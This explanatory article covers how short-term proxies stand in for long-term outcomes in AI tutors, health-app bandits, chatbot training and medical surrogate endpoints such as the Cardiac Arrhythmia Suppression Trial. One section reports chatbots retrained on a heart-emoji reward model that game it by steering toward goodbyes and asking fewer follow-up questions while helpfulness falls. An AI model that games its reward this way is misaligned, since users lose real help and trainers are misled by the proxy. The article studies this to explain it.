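# Short-term proxies for long-term outcomes when AI tries to change people's behaviour

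## Fast measures, slow outcomes and how an AI comes to act on them

Developers build AI tutors, health apps and counselling chatbots to improve people's lives over years, but the software learns from signals that arrive in minutes or weeks, such as a correct answer, a mood rating or an opened message. An early measure that people use in place of a later outcome is a *proxy*, whether or not anyone has checked that it is a good substitute. Medical researchers faced the same problem long before apps existed, because trials that wait for deaths or heart attacks are slow and expensive. They developed most of the theory of when a proxy can replace the later outcome.

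Suppose a pupil doing biology homework tonight gets a question about membrane proteins wrong. The tutoring system can show either a one-line hint, that the prefix "mono-" means single or alone, or the paragraph of the lesson that covers the point. Then the pupil tries again. The result that matters is what the pupil can do years from now, which nobody can observe tonight.

*Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor, run by the non-profit CK-12 Foundation, that gave students one of several kinds of help at random and recorded the results. On one question, 77.4% of students who were given a paragraph to read answered correctly at the second attempt, compared with 69.3% of those given a hint. But the hint scored higher on an estimate of ability over the whole practice session, at 0.195 compared with 0.088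 for the paragraph. The two measures therefore favour different help, though the second comparison is uncertain because each estimate has a margin of about 0.12 either way. Neither measure covers anything after the practice session.

### How feedback becomes behaviour

Every system of this kind has a *reward*, the number that its learning algorithm works to increase. The fast signal enters there.

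The simplest such algorithm is a *bandit*, which takes its name from the gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. It tries each option on some people, records the reward, keeps an average for each option and shifts towards the highest average, while still trying the others now and then in case an early result was luck. Schmucker and colleagues did the trying up front. After the period of random help they computed the mean reward of each kind of help on each question with enough data, and used those means to decide which one the system would show. The reward they settled on was

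reward = 0.4 × (second attempt correct) + 0.6 × (session ability)

By that formula the hint on membrane proteins scores 0.394 and the paragraph 0.363, so a bandit that picks the option with the higher average would show the next student the hint. If the reward were second-attempt success alone, the same algorithm would show the student the paragraph.

Slower measures are harder to learn from, though. Across six science courses, Schmucker and colleagues could detect differences between kinds of help in second-attempt success on 70.5% of questions, but in session ability on only 11.0%, because a whole session's performance varies for so many other reasons. For the average question, choosing help by second-attempt success was the most effective way to raise session ability too. The team therefore had the system choose the help that was best for the second attempt, unless another kind of help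 scored higher on the combined reward by a statistically significant margin. The gap between 0.394 and 0.363 is well within the margin of error, so on the membrane question the system would pick the paragraph. With limited data, optimising a fast, less noisy proxy can advance a slower goal more than optimising the goal directly. An outcome ten years away would be even harder to learn from, and it arrives long after the pupil has left.

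A *contextual* bandit also takes the person's circumstances into account. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes one used in a trial for people with high blood pressure. When a participant's phone registers arrival at a supermarket or restaurant, the algorithm decides whether to send a reminder about low-salt food. It uses Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for each option's expected reward, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the higher draw. The team wanted to reward low-salt choices but could not measure them on the spot, so the reward is whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes. They foresaw that a participant who has learned to choose low-salt food may no longer need the app, and that the algorithm would then treat the unopened app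 as a failed reminder and send fewer. They accepted this because people tire of constant messages anyway.

Bandits treat each decision separately. *Reinforcement learning* in its fuller form handles a sequence of decisions, where tonight's hint changes what the pupil knows tomorrow. The algorithm tries to maximise a running total,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards after successive decisions and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If a tutor makes one decision a day and γ is 0.99, a reward a year from now counts for about a fortieth of one today. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) notes that designers of health apps have little guidance on what γ should be. Raising it to 1 would not settle the matter either, because the rewards in such systems commonly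 come from short-term responses. The sum of a thousand evenings' practice scores is still a practice score.

Language models learn from ratings less directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the heart emoji that users can leave on a chatbot's message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a second model, the *reward model*, on a million examples to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They then adjusted the chatbot so that its replies scored higher with the reward model, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. This process uses no information about the user's life after the conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training a chatbot in commercial use, reports that users often don't give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but do give one to the concrete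 answer that follows. Reward models trained on those ratings came to score wordy answers higher than clarifying questions.

### Proximal and distal outcomes

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) uses two terms from mobile health research. The *distal outcome* is the long-term result that an intervention exists to produce, and a *proximal outcome* is a near-term result that designers tune it to produce because they believe it leads to the distal one. The paper's main example is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests walks of two to five minutes to sedentary adults. The proximal aim is a little more movement during the day, and the distal aim is an active life over the long run. Several proximal outcomes may come before the distal one, and each link in the chain is a hypothesis.

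How distant a "distal" outcome is depends on the study. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), which estimates how repeated activity suggestions affect a later outcome, uses an outcome from the sixth week of a trial. Suggestions late in the study did less for that outcome than early ones, possibly because some participants had already formed the habit. A six-week result doesn't show what happens over years. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that the reward in this field is often a short-term behavioural proxy, and treats its effect on lasting health as "a separate question".

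A proximal outcome becomes a proxy when somebody lets it stand for the distal one. A *surrogate* is a proxy that people use to judge an intervention's effect on a later outcome, and it is *validated* when evidence shows that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the later outcome. A measure can be called a surrogate without being validated, because the standard medical definition, which Weir and Taylor (2022) give in *Informed decision‐making*, requires only that it be "intended to substitute" for one that reflects how patients feel, function or survive. An evaluator who sees higher practice scores under a new tutor and concludes that its pupils will know more as adults is using a surrogate. A bandit with practice scores as its reward uses them in a similar way at every question, with no evaluator present.

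### What the proxy leaves out

An intervention can reach the later outcome through the proxy or around it:

total effect = (effect on the proxy × effect of the proxy on the outcome) + effect that bypasses the proxy

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new hint design gives away more of each answer than the old one, and practice scores rise by 10 points. What pupils learn in earning each point raises their skill some years later by 0.02 of a standard deviation (SD, the usual spread of a measure across people), so the 10 points add 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 SD. But the design also gets pupils used to waiting for help, which lowers their later skill by 0.3 SD. This loss does not appear in practice scores, because help is always available during practice. The net effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 SD, so pupils end up less skilled than they would have been with the old design, even though the proxy improved.

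Of these figures the tutor records only the 10. A million more practice sessions would fix that number to several decimal places and would say nothing about the 0.02 or the −0.3. The sums do show how much hangs on the missing figures, since any bypassing harm greater than 0.2 SD is enough to reverse the sign. (The formula is itself a simplification. It takes a point of practice score to be worth the same to every pupil and under every design.)

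The biostatistician Ross Prentice worked out what it would take to be safe from this. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed keeping the word "surrogate" for measures that meet a strict condition: once we know the proxy, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the proxy and Y for the outcome,

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

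Prentice wrote the condition for rates of death or disease over time, with S as the proxy's whole history up to each moment, but the idea is the same. The proxy must also carry information about the outcome, so that P(Y | S) differs from P(Y). For the tutor, the condition means that two pupils with equal practice scores, one taught with each hint design, must have the same prospects for skill years later. In the invented case, their expected skill differs by 0.3 SD, so practice scores fail the condition. If nothing else drives both practice scores and later skill, the condition amounts to the bypassing term being zero.

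So no measure is a good surrogate for every comparison. Prentice pointed out that blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but would be unlikely to serve for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, practice scores might be a fair basis for choosing between two wordings of a hint, but a poor one for choosing between a hint and a full solution. Prentice's condition is also hard to check, because doing so takes data on the long-term outcome, which the proxy was meant to make it unnecessary to wait for. Failing to find a treatment effect that the proxy doesn't capture is also weak evidence that there is none. A checklist for trial protocols, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important "but of limited usefulness in practice".

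The invented tutor is a case of the *surrogate paradox*: an intervention improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the paradox and showed that it can arise even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions proposed by then. One reason is that an average can rise while some individuals do worse. A hint design might raise the mean practice score by helping strong pupils a lot while weak pupils slip a little. If later skill depends mostly on not falling behind, mean later skill then drops, even without any bypassing effect. Statisticians have since looked for conditions that rule out the paradox. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reviews this work, which includes bounds on the share of individuals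 for whom a favourable proxy could mask harm. The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats raised the death rate.

### Across people and across trials

The evidence for a proxy is usually a correlation across individuals, for example that pupils who score well in practice tend to do well later. This is an *individual-level association*, and researchers can find it in any records that follow people for long enough. Choosing between interventions requires a *trial-level association*, meaning that interventions that improve the proxy more also tend to improve the later outcome more. To find one, researchers need several randomised trials (studies that assign people to conditions by chance, so that later differences can be attributed to the intervention) that each measured both the proxy and the outcome.

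The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose researchers test four hint designs, each in its own trial against the same ordinary hints. The numbers are again invented, and design D is the one from the earlier example.

| Hint design | Rise in practice score (points) | Effect through practice (SD) | Bypassing effect (SD) | Total effect on later skill (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.10 |
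| B | 5 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| C | 8 | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| D | 10 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |

Within each trial, pupils with higher practice scores do better later, but across the trials, the designs that raise practice scores most do least for later skill. A bandit algorithm with practice scores as its reward would settle on D, the only one of the four designs that does harm.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a real example from cancer research. Some women with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no tumour left. At any given time, those patients' risk of relapse or another such event is less than half that of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour clearance explained only about 3% of the variation in its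 effect on event-free survival. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from twelve trials of rather different treatments, but even the top of its range was only 25%. Disease-free survival was a far better proxy in eight breast cancer trials of drugs that target the HER2 protein, given after surgery. Effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival, with a range of 67% to 100%. Both proxies had strong individual-level associations, so nobody could have used those associations to identify the better surrogate.

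Meta's case for using the heart emoji as a proxy rested on an individual-level correlation. Han and colleagues found that giving hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of messages on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Good replies may lead users both to give hearts and to return, but it is equally possible that people who like chatbots tend to do both. When the team randomly assigned users to the retrained chatbots, they measured hearts as the outcome.

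Training on a proxy can also change what the proxy means. *Goodhart's law*, named after economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 point about monetary policy, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Han and colleagues' results are an example. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The team then made those scores part of the training target. When the scores had a small weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%; at three times that weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to get one. After retraining, the share of replies containing "bye" rose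 from 0.72% to 2.8%, and one chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The retrained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

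## The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial and the medical record since

A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which a lower chamber contracts before it has filled with blood. Many patients don't notice them. By the 1980s cardiologists had good evidence that heart attack survivors with many extra beats were more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. They also had a plausible mechanism, since an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, reports that 8% to 15% of patients die in the year after recovery from a heart attack, about half of them suddenly.

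Flecainide and encainide, two drugs that removed the extra beats, reached the US market in 1986 and 1987. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved both for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also gave them to many people with benign extra beats. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989) describes a large marketing campaign that played down the drugs' known ability to cause dangerous rhythms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs in April 1989. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and senior official at the US National Institutes of Health, recalls in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that many doctors thought it would be unethical to test the drugs against a placebo because it seemed so obvious that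 they worked.

Experts agreed less than this suggests. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's reconstruction of the history. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether approval trials had to count deaths or could count extra beats. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support, and he kept critics from reopening the question of whether suppression saved lives. The FDA accepted suppression as the measure, although several of its staff acknowledged that it did not guarantee a therapeutic effect. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of the theory that extra beats trigger sudden death, wrote that only a minority of patients needed to have them suppressed. Leefmann adopts Holman's account without testing it, but it fits the trial evidence of the time. Of the anti-arrhythmic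 drugs tested in heart attack survivors, only beta-blockers had reduced deaths, and those have many effects besides steadying the rhythm.

### A trial of patients in whom the drugs worked

A US government institute ran a pilot study with 500 patients. It showed that a large trial was feasible but was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial, CAST, began enrolling in June 1987 at 27 centres. It accepted people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, averaged at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a portable recorder, and had mild symptoms or none.

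Before randomisation, these patients went through a run-in phase in which doctors openly tried the study drugs on each of them and adjusted the dose, looking for a drug that worked. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the standard as 80% to 90% suppression of the arrhythmia. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that 2,309 people entered this phase and that a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 (75%) of them. The investigators then randomly assigned patients to stay on an active drug or get a placebo. Patients with partial suppression went into a separate substudy, as Epstein, Bigger and colleagues (1991) explain in *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (CAST)*.

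So the proxy had improved in every patient in the main comparison before the comparison began. The run-in had excluded patients whose arrhythmias the drugs did not suppress, which gave the suppression theory a very favourable test. It also meant that a failure could not be explained by the drugs missing their target in too many patients.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim figures for encainide and flecainide. Of 730 patients on the drugs, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) summarises the final results. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

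| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac cause | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac cause | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is 4.8 percentage points, or one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

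The harm showed up only in deaths. Fainting, heart failure, new heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in the two groups. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the manufacturers' pre-trial records on more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of the problem. A doctor who checked the recorder and asked about side effects would have concluded that treatment was going well. How the drugs caused the harm is still uncertain. Eleven patients on the drugs and three on placebo died of shock after a new heart attack, which may mean that the drugs left the heart less able to survive a loss of blood supply.

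Pratt and Moye also noticed that the placebo group's rate of death from arrhythmia was unusually low, about the same as earlier trials had found in heart attack survivors with no arrhythmia. The run-in is a likely reason, because patients whose extra beats are easily suppressed by a drug may have healthier hearts to begin with. *Prediction of cardiac death in patients with a very low ejection fraction* (1995) lists ease of suppression among the predictors of death or cardiac arrest in CAST patients with very weak hearts. If responders did have healthier hearts, a cardiologist would have seen them live longer than non-responders and would naturally have credited the drugs. This kind of individual-level association is persuasive, but it can arise even when the drug is killing some of the responders.

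CAST measured the total effect of the drugs, so it could not separate the effect of suppressing extra beats from the drugs' other effects. Suppression may have saved a few lives while the drugs' toxicity killed many more people, or it may have saved nobody. Other treatments suggest the second explanation. Beta-blockers improve survival in these patients, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. *Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reported a trial in which implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart to stop a lethal rhythm after it starts, extended life.

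The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, but enrolled sicker patients and this time gave some of them a placebo during the early run-in. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that they stopped this trial early too, because patients on moricizine had too many cardiac deaths in their first two weeks on the drug. The original run-in had no placebo group, so it could not have revealed an excess of deaths in those first days.

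The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. If all 200,000 users had faced the excess risk measured in CAST, about 9,700 would have died of it in ten months, but many users were not like the trial's patients. The journalist Thomas Moore, in the book *Deadly Medicine*, alleged a toll comparable to that of a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991. The rates fell steadily throughout, even while the drugs were popular, and the team concluded that 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year could be ruled out. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the team's own figures show that the new drugs did not enlarge the market, so many of their users would probably otherwise have taken older drugs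 of the same broad family. If the older drugs were also harmful, switching between them would have changed national death rates little.

### How often surrogates mislead

CAST became famous because its result was so shocking, which makes it a poor guide to how often surrogates mislead. A better guide is a review of cardiovascular trials that used a surrogate as their main measure and were published in three leading medical journals between 1990 and 2011. The reviewers found 220 such trials, of which 157 (71%) had a positive result. They found later trials measuring clinical outcomes of the same treatments for only 59 of the 220. The later trials confirmed a positive surrogate result in 24 cases and contradicted one in 20.

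Of the 44 positive surrogate results that were later checked, 24 (55%) were confirmed. This rate does not apply to unchecked results, because researchers choose which treatments deserve an expensive outcome trial. When a later trial contradicted the surrogate result, it usually found no benefit, which is a much milder failure than CAST. The reviewers found only three treatments that failed on the surrogate and then showed a benefit on outcomes. They suggest that surrogate trials in cardiology may be more useful for ruling treatments out than for ruling them in.

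Trials that use surrogates also tend to give more favourable results. *Trends in utilization of surrogate endpoints*, another review of cardiovascular trials, found that those with surrogates had about one and a half times the odds of a positive result (odds ratio 1.56, range 1.05 to 2.34). *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites an estimate, from a wider set of treatments, that trials with surrogate measures overstate benefits by more than 40%. Some of this is to be expected, because a drug developed to lower a blood measure will usually lower it, whatever its other effects.

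Even events that matter to patients in their own right can be poor proxies for death. Cardiovascular Business' *Researchers, take note* describes an analysis of 144 trials with 1.2 million patients, in which a treatment's effect on non-fatal heart attacks did not predict its effect on deaths well enough. An earlier European trial of amiodarone, another heart-rhythm drug, measured an outcome even closer to total deaths. Deaths from arrhythmia fell by 35% among the patients who took the drug, but total deaths did not change.

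Outside cardiology, the more common problem is that nobody has published the evidence. In 2018 the FDA issued a table of surrogates that companies may use as the main measure in trials for drug approval. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Emory University epidemiologist Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for the trial-level evidence behind 37 of these surrogates, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, they found no meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several trials) relating effects on the surrogate to effects on any clinical outcome. The other 15 had 54 meta-analyses, covering 109 pairings of a surrogate with an outcome. Of the 59 pairings with a reported correlation, only 10 had a correlation of at least 0.85, the team's threshold for high strength.

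The lack of a meta-analysis does not show that a surrogate fails to predict outcomes, and some of these diseases may have too few trials to pool. But Wallach told MDedge, for *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*, that the FDA itself had described such an analysis as the minimum requirement. According to *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, drug developers treat the surrogates in the table as "accepted" by the agency, regardless of how much evidence supports them.

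Cancer drugs offer a cleaner test, because the FDA's accelerated approval route approves a drug based on a surrogate and then requires a further trial. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 such approvals, granted from 2013 to 2017, for more than five years. The later trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in 20 cases (43%) and showed neither in 19 (41%). The other 7 were still awaiting results. The 43% may be too high, since OncLive's *In 5 Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* notes that the team relied on published data.

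Even after follow-up trials, the FDA again relied on surrogates in 29 of the 48 cases where it converted a cancer drug from accelerated to regular approval. However, the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdraw a drug without clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period studied.

Liu's group has since looked at the 50 products for other diseases that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024, including 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological conditions. Most of the trials behind those approvals used surrogates as their main measure, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. AJMC's *Concerns persist over reliance on surrogate endpoints in FDA accelerated approvals* adds that many of the confirmatory trials, which were supposed to measure clinical outcomes, also used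 surrogates.

### Blood pressure, one drug class at a time

Good evidence supports some surrogates, and blood pressure is the best documented. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, describe the evidence presented to an FDA advisory committee in June 2005, which came from randomised trials with about 500,000 patients in total. A chart shown to the committee plotted each trial as a point, with the drug's effect on systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) on one axis and its effect on major events such as strokes and heart attacks on the other. The points fell close enough to a line that the effect on blood pressure reliably predicted the effect on those events. The case for suppressing extra beats had lacked this kind of trial-level association.

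Analysts examined diuretics, beta-blockers and three newer classes of blood pressure drug separately, because each class might have its own effects that don't depend on blood pressure. Examining each class required a lot of evidence. A later analysis pooled 123 trials with 613,815 people and found that larger falls in systolic pressure came with larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths from any cause. The checklist *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a trial report that relies on this analysis.

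Blood pressure predicts some of these outcomes better than others. Fleming and Powers rate it very good for strokes, weaker for heart attacks and deaths, and poor for heart failure. The later analysis found a clear trend for heart failure, but a trend across many trials can still be badly wrong for a particular drug. The standard example is the blood pressure drug doxazosin. In ALLHAT, a large American trial, patients taking doxazosin developed heart failure about twice as often as patients taking a diuretic, although the two drugs lowered blood pressure by similar amounts.

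A proxy that has worked for one class of drug can mislead when used to justify another, as happened with cholesterol. Statins lower "bad" (LDL) cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a drug of a different class, lowered LDL further when added to a statin and also substantially raised "good" (HDL) cholesterol. Its large outcome trial ended early because more patients were dying on the combination than on the statin alone. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure through a hormone system unrelated to cholesterol, which Fleming and Powers suggest as a possible cause of the extra deaths.

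In type 2 diabetes, a proxy that is sound for one outcome can be misleading for another under the same treatment. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months, is on Fleming and Powers' list of validated surrogates, but only for damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c and won approval on that basis in 1999. Later trials linked the drug to more hospital admissions for heart failure and possibly to more heart attacks. In another trial, ACCORD, more patients died in the group treated intensively enough to lower HbA1c by a further percentage point.

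A stark example after CAST comes from kidney disease. Patients whose kidneys have failed are often anaemic, and the hormone drug epoetin raises their hematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells. The Normal Hematocrit Trial randomly assigned 1,233 such patients to a standard or a high dose. Across the whole trial, patients who reached a higher hematocrit were less likely to die, by about 30% for every ten percentage points. Yet over the same period, the high dose raised hematocrit and increased the rate of death or heart attack by 30%. Nobody could have found this harm by studying hematocrit more closely, because it came partly from clotting, which hematocrit does not measure.

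### HIV and the cost of waiting

A month after the first CAST results appeared in print, the US Institute of Medicine held a meeting on whether blood measures could stand in for illness and death in trials of AIDS drugs. Pink Sheet's *Surrogate Endpoints for AIDS Drugs* reports that Fleming used CAST there as a warning. The warning was especially hard to accept for AIDS drugs, because people with AIDS were dying in large numbers and had few treatments, and a trial that waited for deaths would by design keep some of them from a drug that might have helped.

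The two obvious candidates for a proxy in HIV were the CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that HIV destroys, and the viral load, which measures the virus in the blood. Both change as the disease progresses, but the virus causes the fall in CD4 count. Fleming and Powers give the example of an infected pregnant woman. The lower her CD4 count, the more likely she is to pass HIV to her baby. But giving her a drug late in pregnancy that raises her CD4 count would not protect the baby, because the virus causes both the low count and the risk of transmission. A drug that keeps her viral load low through pregnancy, birth and breastfeeding acts on the cause of transmission.

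Regulators in the US and Europe went on to license drugs based on their effect on viral load, as Ciani, Manyara and Taylor (2022) note in *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints*. Despite its reputation, viral load is only at level 3 of the four-level scale that Fleming and Powers use to grade measures, below true clinical outcomes (level 1) and validated surrogates such as blood pressure (level 2). They consider it "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and only in some treatment settings and for large, lasting effects. They put CD4 count at level 4, as a mere correlate. Trust in viral load is based on knowledge of what causes the disease, while blood pressure is trusted because dozens of trials measured both the proxy and the outcome.

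The case for not waiting is partly arithmetic. In a well-known American trial of blood pressure treatment in older people, strokes and coronary events occurred at a rate of 2.71 per 100 people a year on placebo and 1.87 on treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial needs about

7.84 × (0.0271 × 0.9729 + 0.0187 × 0.9813) / (0.0271 − 0.0187)² ≈ 5,000

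people in each group. Suppose the same trial measured blood pressure instead, and the treatment lowered it by 10 points in a population where the SD is 20. The matching formula gives 2 × 7.84 × (20/10)² ≈ 63 people in each group, and the trial could end within weeks. Real trials show a smaller gap in the same direction. In the review of cardiovascular trials with surrogates mentioned above, *Trends in utilization of surrogate endpoints*, they had 187 patients on average, compared with 1,028 for trials with clinical outcomes.

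If the treatment works, delaying it harms people. Among a million people like those in the blood pressure trial, each year without treatment means about 8,400 strokes and coronary events that the drug would have prevented. But a drug like encainide or flecainide, given to a million patients like those in CAST, would cause about 48,000 extra deaths in ten months. Those deaths outweigh more than five years of the blood pressure drug's benefits, even if a death counts for no more than a stroke. So whether to act early depends heavily on how often treatments with promising surrogate results cause serious harm, rather than merely failing to help. The tally of 24 confirmed results and 20 contradicted ones doesn't distinguish between harm and lack of benefit.

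Supporters of surrogates also point out that a fast measure can spare patients from useless treatments, and *Protocol for the development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* lists the early stopping of ineffective interventions among the benefits. This works only if the proxy captures how the treatment helps. Researchers planning a trial of interferon gamma in children with chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited immune disorder, seriously considered judging the drug by how well the children's blood cells killed bacteria. They counted serious infections instead, and the drug reduced those by 70%. It had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so a smaller, quicker trial using that measure would probably have rejected a good treatment.

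Fast approval can also make later decisions harder. The FDA gave accelerated approval to natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, because it reduced relapses in the short term. Doctors later found that it could cause a rare and often fatal brain infection. Whether patients should accept that risk depends on how well the drug prevents lasting disability, and Fleming and Powers point out that the approval trials had not measured this.

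The time needed to measure a long-term outcome varies greatly with the outcome. CAST enrolled its first patients in June 1987 and produced results on encainide and flecainide in April 1989, 22 months later, because deaths among heart attack survivors are common enough to count quickly. Lauer argues for making more outcome trials cheap enough to run, for instance by building them on existing databases and patient registries.

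## Early childhood and parenting programmes followed for years

Long-term outcomes take far longer to measure in trials of programmes for young children than they did in CAST. A child who starts preschool at four will not have a settled income for twenty years or more, and most evaluations end with a test in the programme's last weeks. The few that continue rely on existing records, as Lauer recommends for medicine. Tax offices, schools and hospitals hold data on nearly everyone, so researchers can find out decades later what became of the children in a trial.

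A programme's measured effect usually shrinks after the programme ends, which researchers call *fade-out*. Later results vary a great deal, as four randomised trials show.

| Trial | Comparison | Sample | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project STAR, Tennessee, 1985–89 | Different classrooms in the same school | 11,571 pupils | Higher test scores in better classrooms | No clear test gain by fourth grade, but higher earnings at 25 to 27 |
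| Tennessee pre-kindergarten, from 2009 | Offer of a place at age four, or a waiting list | 2,990 children | Better early skills, especially literacy | Lower test scores and more rule-breaking by sixth grade |
| Baby's First Years, four US metropolitan areas, from 2018 | $333 or $20 a month for the mother | 1,000 mothers and newborns | More high-frequency brain activity at age one | No detectable effect on brain activity or skills at four |
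| Family Nurse Partnership, England | Nurse home visits, or usual care only | 1,618 young mothers | No benefit on four primary outcomes | Slightly better reading at about seven |

### Kindergarten classrooms and adult earnings

Project STAR tested the effect of class size by having schools randomly assign children to small classes of about 15 or large ones of about 22. The schools planned to keep children in the same type of class until the end of third grade. They also assigned children to classrooms and teachers at random, so researchers could compare classrooms within any school that had several. In *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011) matched 95% of the participants to US tax records and compared the classrooms two decades later.

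The researchers rated each child's classroom by comparing the average end-of-year test score of the child's classmates with the scores of other children in the same school and grade. They left out the child's own score because an able child raises the class average and also tends to earn more later, which would link the rating to earnings even if classrooms made no difference. The rating reflects everything the class shared, including the teacher, the mix of pupils and any nearby building work.

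Being in a kindergarten class one standard deviation better than the school's average raised a child's test score at the end of that year by 6.27 percentile points. A year later, the advantage was about 1.5 points, and by fourth grade, at age nine or ten, it was no longer statistically significant. Yet at ages 25 to 27 these children earned $483 more a year, in a sample whose average earnings were about $15,900.

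Chetty and colleagues also calculated the earnings gain an evaluator would have predicted from each year's test, by multiplying the gain in scores by the ordinary correlation between scores and earnings. The prediction was $588 a year from the kindergarten test and less than $50 a year from the fourth-grade test. The kindergarten prediction was nearly right, so an evaluator who waited four years and relied on the later test would have dismissed a real benefit.

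STAR provides both of the associations that matter for judging a proxy. Across individuals, each extra percentile on the kindergarten test went with $94 more in annual earnings, after allowing for family background. Across classrooms, whatever raised scores by one percentile raised earnings by about $76. The second figure is close to a trial-level association, with each classroom as a small intervention, and it roughly agrees with the first. (An able pupil can also lift classmates' scores, which would inflate the second figure, but the team calculated that this could explain less than a fifth of the link.)

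The score-based rating still explained only about a fifth of the variance in classrooms' effects on later earnings. A classroom one standard deviation better than average by this measure of earnings raised each pupil's later income by $1,520 a year. A school that chose classrooms by their test scores would do better than chance, but would often miss the ones that raised later income most.

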